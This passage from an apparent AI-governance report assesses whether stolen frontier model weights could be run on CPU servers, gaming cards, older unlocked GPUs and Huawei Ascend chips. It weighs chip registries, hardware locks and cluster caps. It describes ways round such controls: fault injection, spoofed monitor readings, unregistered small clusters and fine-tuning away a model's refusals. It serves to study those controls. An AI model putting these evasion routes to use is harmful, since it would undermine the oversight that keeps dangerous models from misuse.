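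Speed also depends on the kernels, the short routines that do the heavy arithmetic and that engineers tune for a particular chip. On the Xeon server, SGLang took 68 milliseconds per token with its new kernels, and llama.cpp took 172. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens took SGLang 1.9 seconds and llama.cpp 24.5. Part of the gap comes from how each program used the machine. llama.cpp ran a separate copy on each processor because a single copy spread over both was even slower.

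Such work takes skilled people time. Intel's team described its contribution as the work of "the past few months". Gains can come faster on newer accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that software changes alone raised one AMD chip's throughput 7.7-fold in 25 days of March 2026.

Once someone has done the work for an open model, though, everyone can use it. SGLang's documentation already lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models as optimised for Intel's server processors from the fourth Xeon generation onwards. A stolen model with a similar design would need little extra work to run on those chips, but Huawei's accelerators need their own software. An unusual design would take longer to support, so keeping the design secret might delay a thief, but it probably wouldn't stop a competent team.

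### Measured speeds

Wang and colleagues report the fastest of these results on ordinary servers. Their machine has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, 1.15 TB of ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second, and two RTX 5090s. R1 ran at 21.5 tokens per second in its original 8-bit format and at 28 in the 4-bit version. Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, ran at 22.4.

| Model and precision | Machine | Program | Tokens per second, one user | Source |
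|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | Two 32-core CPUs | llama.cpp | 4.5 | kvcache-ai |
| DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | Two 32-core CPUs, 14 GB of GPU memory | KTransformers | 11.3 | kvcache-ai |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | Two Xeon 6980P, no GPU | llama.cpp | 5.8 | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit integer | Two Xeon 6980P, no GPU | SGLang | 14.7 | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit floating-point | Two Xeon 6980P, no GPU | SGLang | 12.9 | LMSYS |
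| DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090 cards | KTransformers | 22 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090 cards | Wang and colleagues' own | 28 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090 cards | Wang and colleagues' own | 21.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090 cards | Wang and colleagues' own | 22.4 | Wang and colleagues |

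The people who ran these tests were all promoting their own program or chip, and they used different machines and prompts, so differences of a few tokens per second between the rows mean little. Across the tests, though, a well-equipped server generally produces roughly 10 to 30 tokens per second. Long conversations slow it down. With 128,000 tokens of earlier text, the 4-bit version of R1 fell from 28 to 19 tokens per second on Wang and colleagues' system.

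At $3 per gigabyte, the memory in that machine would cost about $3,500, and two RTX 5090s cost about $4,000 at launch. With processors, a motherboard and other parts, the total would probably be in the low tens of thousands of dollars. Small companies and many criminal groups could afford that.

Some desktop computers are an alternative, because their CPU and GPU share one large pool of fast memory. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB of memory, with a bandwidth of 819 GB per second, for about $9,500 at launch. It can hold the 4-bit version of R1 but not the original 8-bit weights. Its bandwidth would limit the 4-bit version to about 37 tokens per second, and real speeds would be lower, as they are on servers. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash would fit comfortably. It has 285 billion weights, according to DeepSeek, with 13 billion active, so even at 8 bits each token requires reading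 only 13 GB of weights. Neither V4-Pro nor K3 would fit on one such machine at its published precision.

Gaming cards alone are the least convenient option for a very large model. They have enough bandwidth and computing power, but too little memory. Even the 4-bit version of R1 would fill 13 RTX 5090s, and users' conversations would need more memory on top of that. In the tests above, the gaming cards worked alongside a CPU whose memory held most of the model.

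### One slow copy or thousands of users

Wang and colleagues take 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, as the baseline for a responsive cloud service. An ordinary server can reach that speed for one user. At 21.5 tokens per second, it would generate about 1.9 million tokens a day, and a long piece of reasoning of 100,000 tokens would take about 80 minutes.

The machine is much slower for each user when several share it. Each user's next token needs its own selection of experts, so the server must read more weights at every step. When Wang and colleagues served six users at once, total output rose only 1.61-fold, to about 35 tokens per second, or fewer than six per user. A larger, intermediate machine with eight NVIDIA L20 data-centre cards and an Intel processor produced 88 tokens per second for eight users, according to kvcache-ai.

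In a data centre with thousands of users, many tokens need the same expert at once, so the chip can read that expert's weights once and use them for many tokens. Memory bandwidth then matters less and arithmetic matters more. R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, two for each active weight. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) gives 21.3 trillion operations per second as the best sustained rate on one Xeon processor. At that rate, the processor could handle fewer than 300 tokens per second, even with no delays from memory.

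An H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB per second, nearly six times that of the processor in the first example. Its peak arithmetic rate on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion operations per second. Real programs fall short of that peak, but even half of it would be more than 20 times the rate LMSYS reports for that Xeon. Such a processor is therefore much less of a handicap when serving one user than when serving many.

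Newer systems widen the gap. In LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025), a rack of NVIDIA GB200 chips produced 13,000 R1 tokens per second for each GPU assigned to generating answers. A thief would need about 600 of Wang and colleagues' servers, each running a single stream, to match one of those GPUs.

The speed of reading long prompts also depends mainly on arithmetic speed, because the machine can process many prompt tokens together. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would need about 100 seconds to read 32,000 tokens. Their system sends the weights through the gaming card to read the prompt and finishes within 30 seconds. Reading speed matters for AI agents, which may have to read long documents or large amounts of code before writing anything useful.

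### The case for exempting consumer hardware

Aarne and Petrie say that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre GPUs, and are arguably better value. They still think an exemption for these cards is likely to work, because a state or a large company could hardly gather enough of them without attracting attention. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice, and sellers could have to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary customers. They also doubt that anyone could ever train a very powerful model across a large number of home computers.

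They also suggest modest precautions, such as a small tax on high-bandwidth networking, which could encourage manufacturers to sell consumer chips that are hard to combine into large clusters. Games consoles already make it difficult to run arbitrary software. Governments would also have to review the limits as technology changed.

In March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a short version of Scher and Thiergart's report. MIRI's *Summary* reaches a similar conclusion about most CPUs and about GPUs outside data centres, which it describes as too weak to need monitoring "for now". States would have to revisit that judgement as algorithms improved. But the passage is about checking that nobody is training models at large scale, and it doesn't address whether the same hardware could run a finished model that somebody had stolen.

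### Does an argument about training hold for a leaked model?

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips that exchange data constantly, so the owner has to collect them and connect them with fast links. Running a finished model requires only one machine per copy, and the copies don't need to communicate. A group with twenty servers in twenty different offices could therefore run twenty copies. Limits on networking would not hinder it much, and there would be no suspicious cluster to notice.

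The argument about stockpiles still holds for someone who wants to offer a stolen model to the public or run it on a scale that rivals a large AI company. That person would need tens of thousands of ordinary servers, and enough electricity and staff to run them. Data-centre chips would be much cheaper to run for the same output, which is a good reason to concentrate enforcement on them.

But a small group that wants help with one weapon design or a few break-ins doesn't need to serve the public and can wait 80 minutes for an answer. The danger depends more on what the model can do with a couple of million tokens a day than on the number of chips.

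Such a group could also change the model. Its developer will normally have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but MIRI's *Summary* warns that no current defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around such training. kvcache-ai says its software can fine-tune the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 with 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. Three RTX 5090s together have more than 70 GB. The method, LoRA, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged, which is far less demanding than training a model from scratch.

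Aarne and Petrie partly anticipate this objection. Their main answer is still that powerful weights should stay out of reach, but they admit that even small amounts of computing power could be a serious threat, in which case the world would have to rely on law enforcement and intelligence agencies with their own AI tools. They also argue that whoever has the most computing power will keep getting the best models and can use them for defence. That helps in the long run, but someone could do a lot of harm before the defences caught up.

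The exemption for gaming cards is probably still right. A lock on new cards would not affect the CPU servers, and Intel's test shows that a server can run R1 without a GPU. An estimate of residual compute in H100-equivalents would also understate what those servers can do, because it leaves out memory. The two Xeons can hold and run a model too large for eight H100s. Governments could try to register every server with a terabyte of memory, but many of those servers run databases for banks, hospitals and online shops.

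## How many older data-centre GPUs are there, and can they be counted, converted or retired?

A few large companies own most data-centre GPUs, so a scheme is more likely to reach these chips than gaming cards or ordinary servers. NVIDIA's A100 and its predecessors lack the circuits that a lock needs. They make up a small and shrinking part of the world's AI computing power, but they could still run tens of thousands of copies of a leaked model. Far more computing power is in newer chips that have the circuits but may not be using them.

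### Security functions by generation

NVIDIA's V100, from the Volta generation of 2017, could check that its firmware was authentic. The Turing and Ampere generations added more safeguards, including protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip at the right moment so that it skips a security check. Hopper, which began with the H100, was the first generation that could prove to a remote key-holder what it was running, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* lists the H100 as the GPU an operator needs. Blackwell, which followed in late 2024, keeps the feature.

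The GB10, a small chip in the Blackwell generation, does not support confidential computing, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A scheme would therefore have to enrol chips by model, not by generation.

A GPU's protections also depend on the rest of the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the host CPU must be an AMD or Intel model with particular security extensions, so an H100 paired with an older CPU would need a new server. The mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs at once works only in one type of air-cooled server, and NVIDIA requires recent drivers and firmware for it.

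This requirement may exclude much of the Blackwell stock. The most popular Blackwell system by far is the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs, which were not on the list of supported hosts in August 2025. A reply in the forum thread says that only the GB10 lacks support, so the larger Grace systems may be supported despite not being listed. If they aren't, most Blackwell GPUs have the right circuits but are paired with an unsupported CPU.

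AMD's server CPUs can protect one half of a locked model, but that doesn't show whether its Instinct GPUs can protect the other. In a careful count, each Instinct GPU model would stay outside the lock until AMD shows that the GPU can prove its identity and hide the weights from the server's owner.

### The stock of each generation

NVIDIA does not regularly publish how many GPUs it sells, so Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the number from the company's revenue. It splits each quarter's sales between GPU generations, using what NVIDIA tells investors, and divides each share by an estimated price per GPU. By this estimate, NVIDIA had shipped 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding the versions made for China. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, put sales outside China at 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells.

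A Hopper counts as one H100-equivalent. By NVIDIA's specifications, a Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a Hopper, so the Blackwells total 6.4 to 7.5 million H100-equivalents.

A separate Epoch AI chart covers the older chips up to the end of 2024. At that point, Hopper made up 77 per cent of NVIDIA's total computing power, Ampere 21 per cent and Volta 2 per cent. If the chart counts 16-bit operations, as its totals suggest, the Ampere chips were equivalent to about 830,000 H100s, or 2.6 million A100s, and the Volta chips to about 80,000 H100s.

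These numbers may be too high. The chart's Ampere total rises by the equivalent of 1.7 million A100s over the year to early 2023. NVIDIA earned $11.3 billion from AI computing in roughly the same period, enough to account for 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s at Epoch AI's estimated price of $10,000 to $15,000 each. Cheaper Ampere cards may explain part of the gap if they offered more arithmetic per dollar. The chart could still overstate the Ampere stock by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, which would put the total for all pre-Hopper chips between 400,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents.

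| Generation | Can it hold a locked model? | Estimated stock, in H100-equivalents | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | No | Up to 80,000 | End of 2024 |
| Ampere | No | 0.4 to 0.8 million | End of 2024 |
| Hopper | Yes, with the feature on and a suitable CPU | 4.0 to 4.3 million | October 2025 |
| Blackwell | Mostly, but support for Grace systems is doubtful | 6.4 to 7.5 million | October 2025 |

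On these figures, pre-Hopper chips made up roughly 4 to 8 per cent of the NVIDIA total in October 2025. Their share is probably below 4 per cent now, if the total has kept growing at its usual rate. The ranges in the table cover only the disagreements described above, so the true uncertainty is wider. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 per cent interval of about 1.5-fold in either direction, though Epoch is most confident in its NVIDIA figures.

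The count also leaves out gaming cards and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. It covers AMD only from 2024, so it misses AMD's older GPUs. It treats sales of the L40, a lesser NVIDIA data-centre card from 2023, as zero, although one analyst forecast that they would reach $2 billion to $3 billion that year.

Even the low estimate means more than a million A100s. Sixteen A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold DeepSeek's R1 at 8 bits per weight, with memory left over for users' conversations. If every A100 had that much memory, the whole stock could run about 80,000 copies.

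The 10 to 12 million H100-equivalents in Hopper and Blackwell chips are a bigger unknown. Their protected mode is off by default, and sales figures don't show which owners have turned it on. Until a scheme has enrolled these chips one by one, it is safest to assume that nearly all of them do not participate.

### How fast the old share shrinks

Suppose that every new chip enforces the lock from some starting date, and that total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year. If all the older chips keep working, their share after *t* years is

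1 ÷ *g*ᵗ.

| Yearly growth in total capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

The 2.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for NVIDIA chips since 2019. The 3.3-fold rate assumes that the recent building boom continues, and the lowest rate assumes that it fades. A slowdown in chip-making would leave the unlocked chips with a large share for much longer.

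A falling share is a poor guide to how many copies of a stolen model the old chips could run. Ampere's share of NVIDIA's computing power fell from 87 to 21 per cent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but only because NVIDIA sold so many Hoppers. The amount of Ampere computing power rose by about a tenth over the same two years.

The absolute amount falls only as chips fail or their owners scrap them, which takes years. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at between three and six years, though exact figures are disputed. Because the stock grows quickly, most of it is young on any given date. At 2.3-fold annual growth, 57 per cent of all computing power is less than a year old and 81 per cent is less than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, about 81 per cent of the old stock would still be running three years after the starting date, 57 per cent after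 four years and none after five.

Breakdowns alone would not reduce the stock much faster. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Even if every interruption had permanently disabled one GPU, the loss would have been about 20 per cent a year. Many interruptions need only a restart or a spare part, so the real rate was probably much lower.

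A chip that leaves a large data centre may have years of use left. A cloud company may replace a working A100 and sell it because a newer chip does the same work with less electricity. Someone running a stolen model would care less about the electricity bill. Resale moves chips from a few owners who keep good records to many who may not.

### Why the starting date slips

The calculation above begins on the day every new chip enforces the lock. That day is some way off for a lock that has to withstand the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding their hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years from the time manufacturers start work. NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules, but they cite reports that the company takes about three years to make a major change.

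The rest of their estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, given in an earlier section, is the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation of chips takes to displace the old one from frontier development. That part matters less for a leaked model, because the displaced chips could still run it.

At 2.3-fold annual growth, delaying the lock by one more year leaves 2.3 times as much computing power on unlocked chips. A four-year delay would leave 28 times as much, if growth lasted that long.

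An old design can keep selling after its replacement goes on sale. In the spring of 2025, Blackwell made up about 70 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre computing sales, and the company described the transition as nearly complete, but sales of the older Hopper chips rose in the following quarter. A scheme would therefore need a date after which nobody may sell the unprotected design.

Governments could start sooner by using the confidential computing already built into Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. This early lock would help against hackers and dishonest staff, but much less against a state that owns the data centre.

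### A census and a registry

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips that lack their mechanism, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a limited number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. The threshold for registration could be low, since keeping a list is cheap. The census would also make it much easier to impose stricter oversight later if the old chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

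Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen chips to check that the registered owner still had them and had not connected them into a powerful unregistered cluster. They would also check data centres for unregistered chips, and chip factories for unregistered production.

Random inspection would work well against a large diversion. Suppose a company owns 10,000 A100s and has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips at random is almost certain to pick a missing one. If the company has moved only 16, enough for one copy of R1, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. A full count by serial number would reveal the loss, but the company could report the missing chips as broken. Aarne and Petrie want failed flexHEG devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction, and the same rule would be useful for old GPUs.

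Random checks of registered chips cannot find chips that were never registered, such as smuggled GPUs. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a government could press companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data centre. They rely on intelligence agencies to look for front companies and for unexplained buildings in satellite images. Those methods suit a hidden facility with many thousands of chips, but a satellite image would not show two servers in a back room.

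Aarne and Petrie think a census could shrink the unregistered stock to a size comparable to other marginal sources of compute, such as gaming cards. That may be enough to enforce a limit on training. But if the census missed 1 per cent of a million A100s, those 10,000 chips could run about 600 copies of R1.

### Converting the chips

Hoppers in suitable servers are the easiest to convert, since the operator only has to switch the mode and perhaps update the software. The owner can switch the mode back just as easily, so a registry would have to record the setting, and inspectors or regular attestation would have to confirm it.

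Petrie and Aarne suggest that a manufacturer might update the firmware on existing chips so that they stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation. Only the manufacturer could do this, because the chips accept only firmware that it has signed. The update might even work on A100s, which already authenticate their firmware. But an owner who wanted to keep an unrestricted chip could refuse the update. An attacker with physical access might also load unauthorised firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

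For chips without the right circuits, Petrie and Aarne consider adding a guarantee processor, the small security computer in their flexHEG design, from outside.

A monitoring device could go on a card in a spare expansion slot, where it might read the GPU's memory directly and look for an unapproved model. But the data would pass through several other components on the way, and a sophisticated owner might feed the device false readings.

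It could also replace the network card that connects the server to the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne find this promising because large workloads have to send data through that card, and Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVL72 racks. This would work less well against a leaked model that fits in one server, because the GPUs can exchange data over their internal links and the owner can load the weights from a local disk. The network card could then monitor little besides short questions and answers, unless it also inspected the GPUs' memory.

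Replacing the server's management module would be even easier, but that module is off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake.

Any part added to a GPU needs an enclosure around both, or the owner can remove the part. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that cover anything from one circuit board to a whole rack. A large enclosure needs less tailoring to a particular chip and is quicker to design. But one successful break-in would expose many GPUs, and technicians could not open the enclosure to replace a faulty part. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for each of the newest chips. A tamper response can still work on old hardware, for example through capacitors that destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. Fuses spread through the chip would be more effective, but the manufacturer would have to build them in from the start.

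With all this in place, an A100 could in principle become a participating chip, because the added processor would do the proving for it. It is doubtful that anyone would pay for this, since the added hardware needs careful installation on machines that their owners may soon replace, and nobody has yet done it at scale.

### Buying the old chips back

Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would hand over some of the old chips for retrofitting. A government could also buy the chips and destroy them. At the original price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, 1.3 to 2.6 million A100s would cost $13 billion to $39 billion, and used chips should cost less. That sum is large but not absurd compared with the $111 billion NVIDIA earned from AI computing in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year. The Hoppers would be harder to buy up. Huang valued the 4 million sold outside China at $100 billion, and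 many of them are still in valuable use.

A purchase scheme would mainly attract owners who don't particularly want to keep their chips, so it would miss the few chips that someone wanted to hide. It would still shrink the supply of second-hand A100s and make an unusual buyer easier to notice.

### A cap on unmonitored clusters

States could limit how many chips anyone may connect without supervision, instead of trying to find every chip. MIRI's draft international agreement would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This would severely limit unmonitored training. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s over 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The same amount of work would take almost 20 years on 16 H100s.

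Running the finished model is well within the cap. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what R1 needs. If each token takes 74 billion operations, they could produce about 21,000 tokens per second even at a tenth of their peak 16-bit rate, enough to serve about a thousand people at 20 tokens per second each.

The unit makes the cap looser for older chips. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, so an owner could connect 50 A100s and stay within the limit. They would have about 4 terabytes of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, and nearly twice the total memory bandwidth. The cap is also looser for the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory but counts the same as an H100. Sixteen H200s could hold Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 terabytes and would not fit on 16 H100s.

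A cap on each cluster also does not limit how many clusters someone may own. Each could run its own copy of the model without connecting to the others, so inspectors checking for illegal connections would find none.

Lowering the cap's limit on H100-equivalents would be a clumsy way to tighten it, since the limit would have to fall below six to stop owners from connecting sixteen A100s. A threshold based on GPU memory would work better. Registration starting at 600 gigabytes would cover every server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, whatever their speed. At eight to a server, 1.3 million A100s would fill about 160,000 servers, which is manageable for a registry but far too many to inspect often.

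## Can Chinese accelerators run such models, and would China join a lock?

A registry of older GPUs could start from NVIDIA's sales records, and the American government has authority over NVIDIA. It has no such authority over the Chinese companies that design accelerators for their home market. Those accelerators can run very large models, and they will enforce a lock only if Beijing wants them to.

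### The chips

Huawei's Ascend is the largest line of Chinese accelerators. Its main chip of 2025, the 910C, joins two older 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The next series, the 950, has two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR, meant for processing prompts, has slower, cheaper memory than the 950DT, which is meant for generating answers and for training.

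| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Formats of 8 bits or fewer | Planned or actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 8-bit integers | Early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point | Late 2026 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8-bit integers and floating-point | 2022 |

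The release dates for the 950 series come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. Huawei expects the next generation, the 960, to double the 950's computing power and memory. It has since brought the first version of the 960 forward to early 2027.

By Huawei's figures, a 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The 950PR also has about half the H100's memory bandwidth, and it matches the H100's 8-bit rate only when it works with 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 lacks. These specifications do not support the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* that the 950PR falls between the H100 and NVIDIA's later H200.

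Memory capacity matters more to someone who wants to run a leaked model, and the Ascends have a lot of it. Eight 910Cs or 950PRs hold 1,024 GB, enough for DeepSeek's R1 at 8 bits per weight, while eight H100s have too little memory for it. R1's weights are 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C has no circuits for arithmetic in that format, so a program would have to convert the weights, as Intel's engineers did on their Xeon server.

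Cambricon is another major Chinese supplier, and Fortune (2025) reported a 4,300 per cent surge in its revenue. Hygon sells accelerators as well as server CPUs, and T-Head designs chips for its parent company, Alibaba. Baidu and Biren also make their own. Soon after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that the 950PR was the only Chinese accelerator to support 8-bit floating-point numbers. If so, the other makers' chips at that time would need the same conversion as the 910C.

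### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei's reported targets have shifted. In late 2025, the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Its target for the whole Ascend line was up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon used in finished chips. By the spring, Tom's Hardware reported a target of about 750,000 950PRs for the year and expected demand to exceed it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already placed orders.

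Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The 950PR figure, half of the 2026 total, is Huawei's reported target, so the estimate is not fully independent of Huawei. Epoch AI checked that Chinese factories could supply enough memory for that many chips, but the figure will be too high if Huawei misses the target.

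The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier plan. Each 910C or 950 contains two processor dies, so 1.5 million chips need about 3 million dies, nearly twice the 1.6 million that Bloomberg's sources gave. The 950's dies are much smaller than the 910C's, so Huawei can get more of them from each silicon wafer, which may explain some of the difference. Huawei may also have raised its plans.

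The 1.5 million chips have the arithmetic throughput of 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's. The Ascends compare better on memory. They have about 182 million gigabytes, about as much as 2.3 million H100s have, assuming Epoch AI's mix of models and the smaller 96 GB version of the 950DT that it expects for 2026. At eight chips per copy, one year's output could run nearly 190,000 copies of R1.

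Memory also limits production. A disassembled 910C contained processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Smuggled memory or wider use of the slower kind in the 950PR would raise that number.

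For now most of the chips stay in China. Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei could not meet demand even at home and exported only small volumes, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, a translated Reuters report. Many of the chips sit in large installations. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's production in 2026. An inspector could find a data centre of that size fairly easily, if China allowed inspections.

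### Has Huawei overtaken NVIDIA in China?

At the same event, Xu told reporters he thought Ascend's share of the Chinese market should be larger than NVIDIA's. He gave no figures and said reliable data on NVIDIA's share were hard to get. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) turned this into the headline claim that Ascend had already passed NVIDIA in sales.

Outside evidence makes the claim plausible. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' combined share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. TrendForce expects the share of Chinese chip companies to rise from 46 to 56 per cent, and that of chips internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20 to 23 per cent. The 56 per cent includes Cambricon and others, but Huawei would need well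 under half of it to beat NVIDIA. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) had already found that Huawei overtook NVIDIA as China's leading source of new AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

Huawei passed NVIDIA in China in large part because NVIDIA could hardly sell there, so its lead is little evidence of how its chips would do in an open market. The lead still matters for a lock, because a growing majority of the new AI chips in China come from companies that no American rule can bind. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 86 per cent of the country's demand by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

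### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek's V4 is the best-documented case of a very large model running on Chinese accelerators. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* quotes an analyst who took the release as proof that top Chinese models can run on Chinese hardware. Huawei said its chips were also used for some of the training.

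Huawei's engineers reportedly worked directly with DeepSeek before V4's release. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not NVIDIA or AMD, early access to tune its software, so Huawei could announce on release day that its whole range of large Ascend systems was ready to run the model. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their cloud services within hours.

That speed followed a much longer effort. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Huawei's teams worked until the end of April to get the 910B and 910C to meet customer demand for it. DeepSeek later tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips. ServerNews reports that by autumn 2026 DeepSeek had been working with Huawei's chips for more than a year.

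Most of the published work is in the layers between the model and the chip. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its core software (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). These included TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and libraries for multiplying matrices, computing attention and moving data between a model's experts. In December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the system it uses to serve a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascends. According to EconoTimes (*DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips*, 2026), the code covers computing, communication, memory and scheduling, and already handles large-scale traffic. Other companies can now start from this code (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

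Analysts disagree about how far this software has come. Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis call Huawei's ecosystem mature and well developed. Epoch AI thinks CANN, Huawei's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA, is still years behind. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Shan and Patel looked mainly at DeepSeek's own models, which skilled engineers from DeepSeek and Huawei had spent a great deal of time on. A model with a different design would be a harder test.

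Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training, which is far more complex. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals still train largely on NVIDIA's chips. Anyone who steals a finished model avoids that problem, because the developer has already done the training.

The thief may still want to alter the model, for example to remove its refusals, and Ascends may be good enough for that. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-weight V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data, and in this case it adjusted all of the weights. Shenzhen is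 Huawei's home city, so its government is not a neutral source. But the claim is modest for a cluster that would have had 128 terabytes of memory.

### A stolen model would arrive without help

DeepSeek designed V4 with Huawei's chips in mind and answered Huawei's questions. A team in China trying to run a stolen American model would get neither kind of help from the model's developer. It would have the weights and perhaps the program that runs them, written for NVIDIA's GPUs or another company's chips.

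R1 is a closer comparison than V4. DeepSeek had built it for NVIDIA's hardware, and Huawei then had to adapt its own chips and software. It took about four months to produce a service that could keep up with customer demand, and running a few copies for a government laboratory would need much less tuning. But R1 was an open model, and DeepSeek had published its design. If the design were secret, the team would first have to work out what each part of the model did.

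The team would also need to check that its version was correct. A small error in one kernel may not stop a model from writing fluent text, but it can make the answers worse in ways that are hard to notice. DeepSeek could compare the Ascend version of V4 with its own results on NVIDIA's chips. A thief could similarly run the stolen program on a few NVIDIA GPUs, which are not hard to find in China, and check that the Ascends produced the same numbers. If the model were on sale, the thief could also make a rougher check by comparing answers with the public service.

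A small group may not need Ascends, because it could run the model on those same NVIDIA GPUs, which the model was written for, without adapting it. Ascends become important when a state wants to run thousands of copies, and a state could afford engineers to adapt the model. DeepSeek's published libraries would save them part of the work if the stolen model used similar experts and attention layers. A reasonable guess is that a skilled team would need months to adapt an ordinary design, but nobody has published a test with a model whose developer refused to help.

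### China's share of the world's computing power

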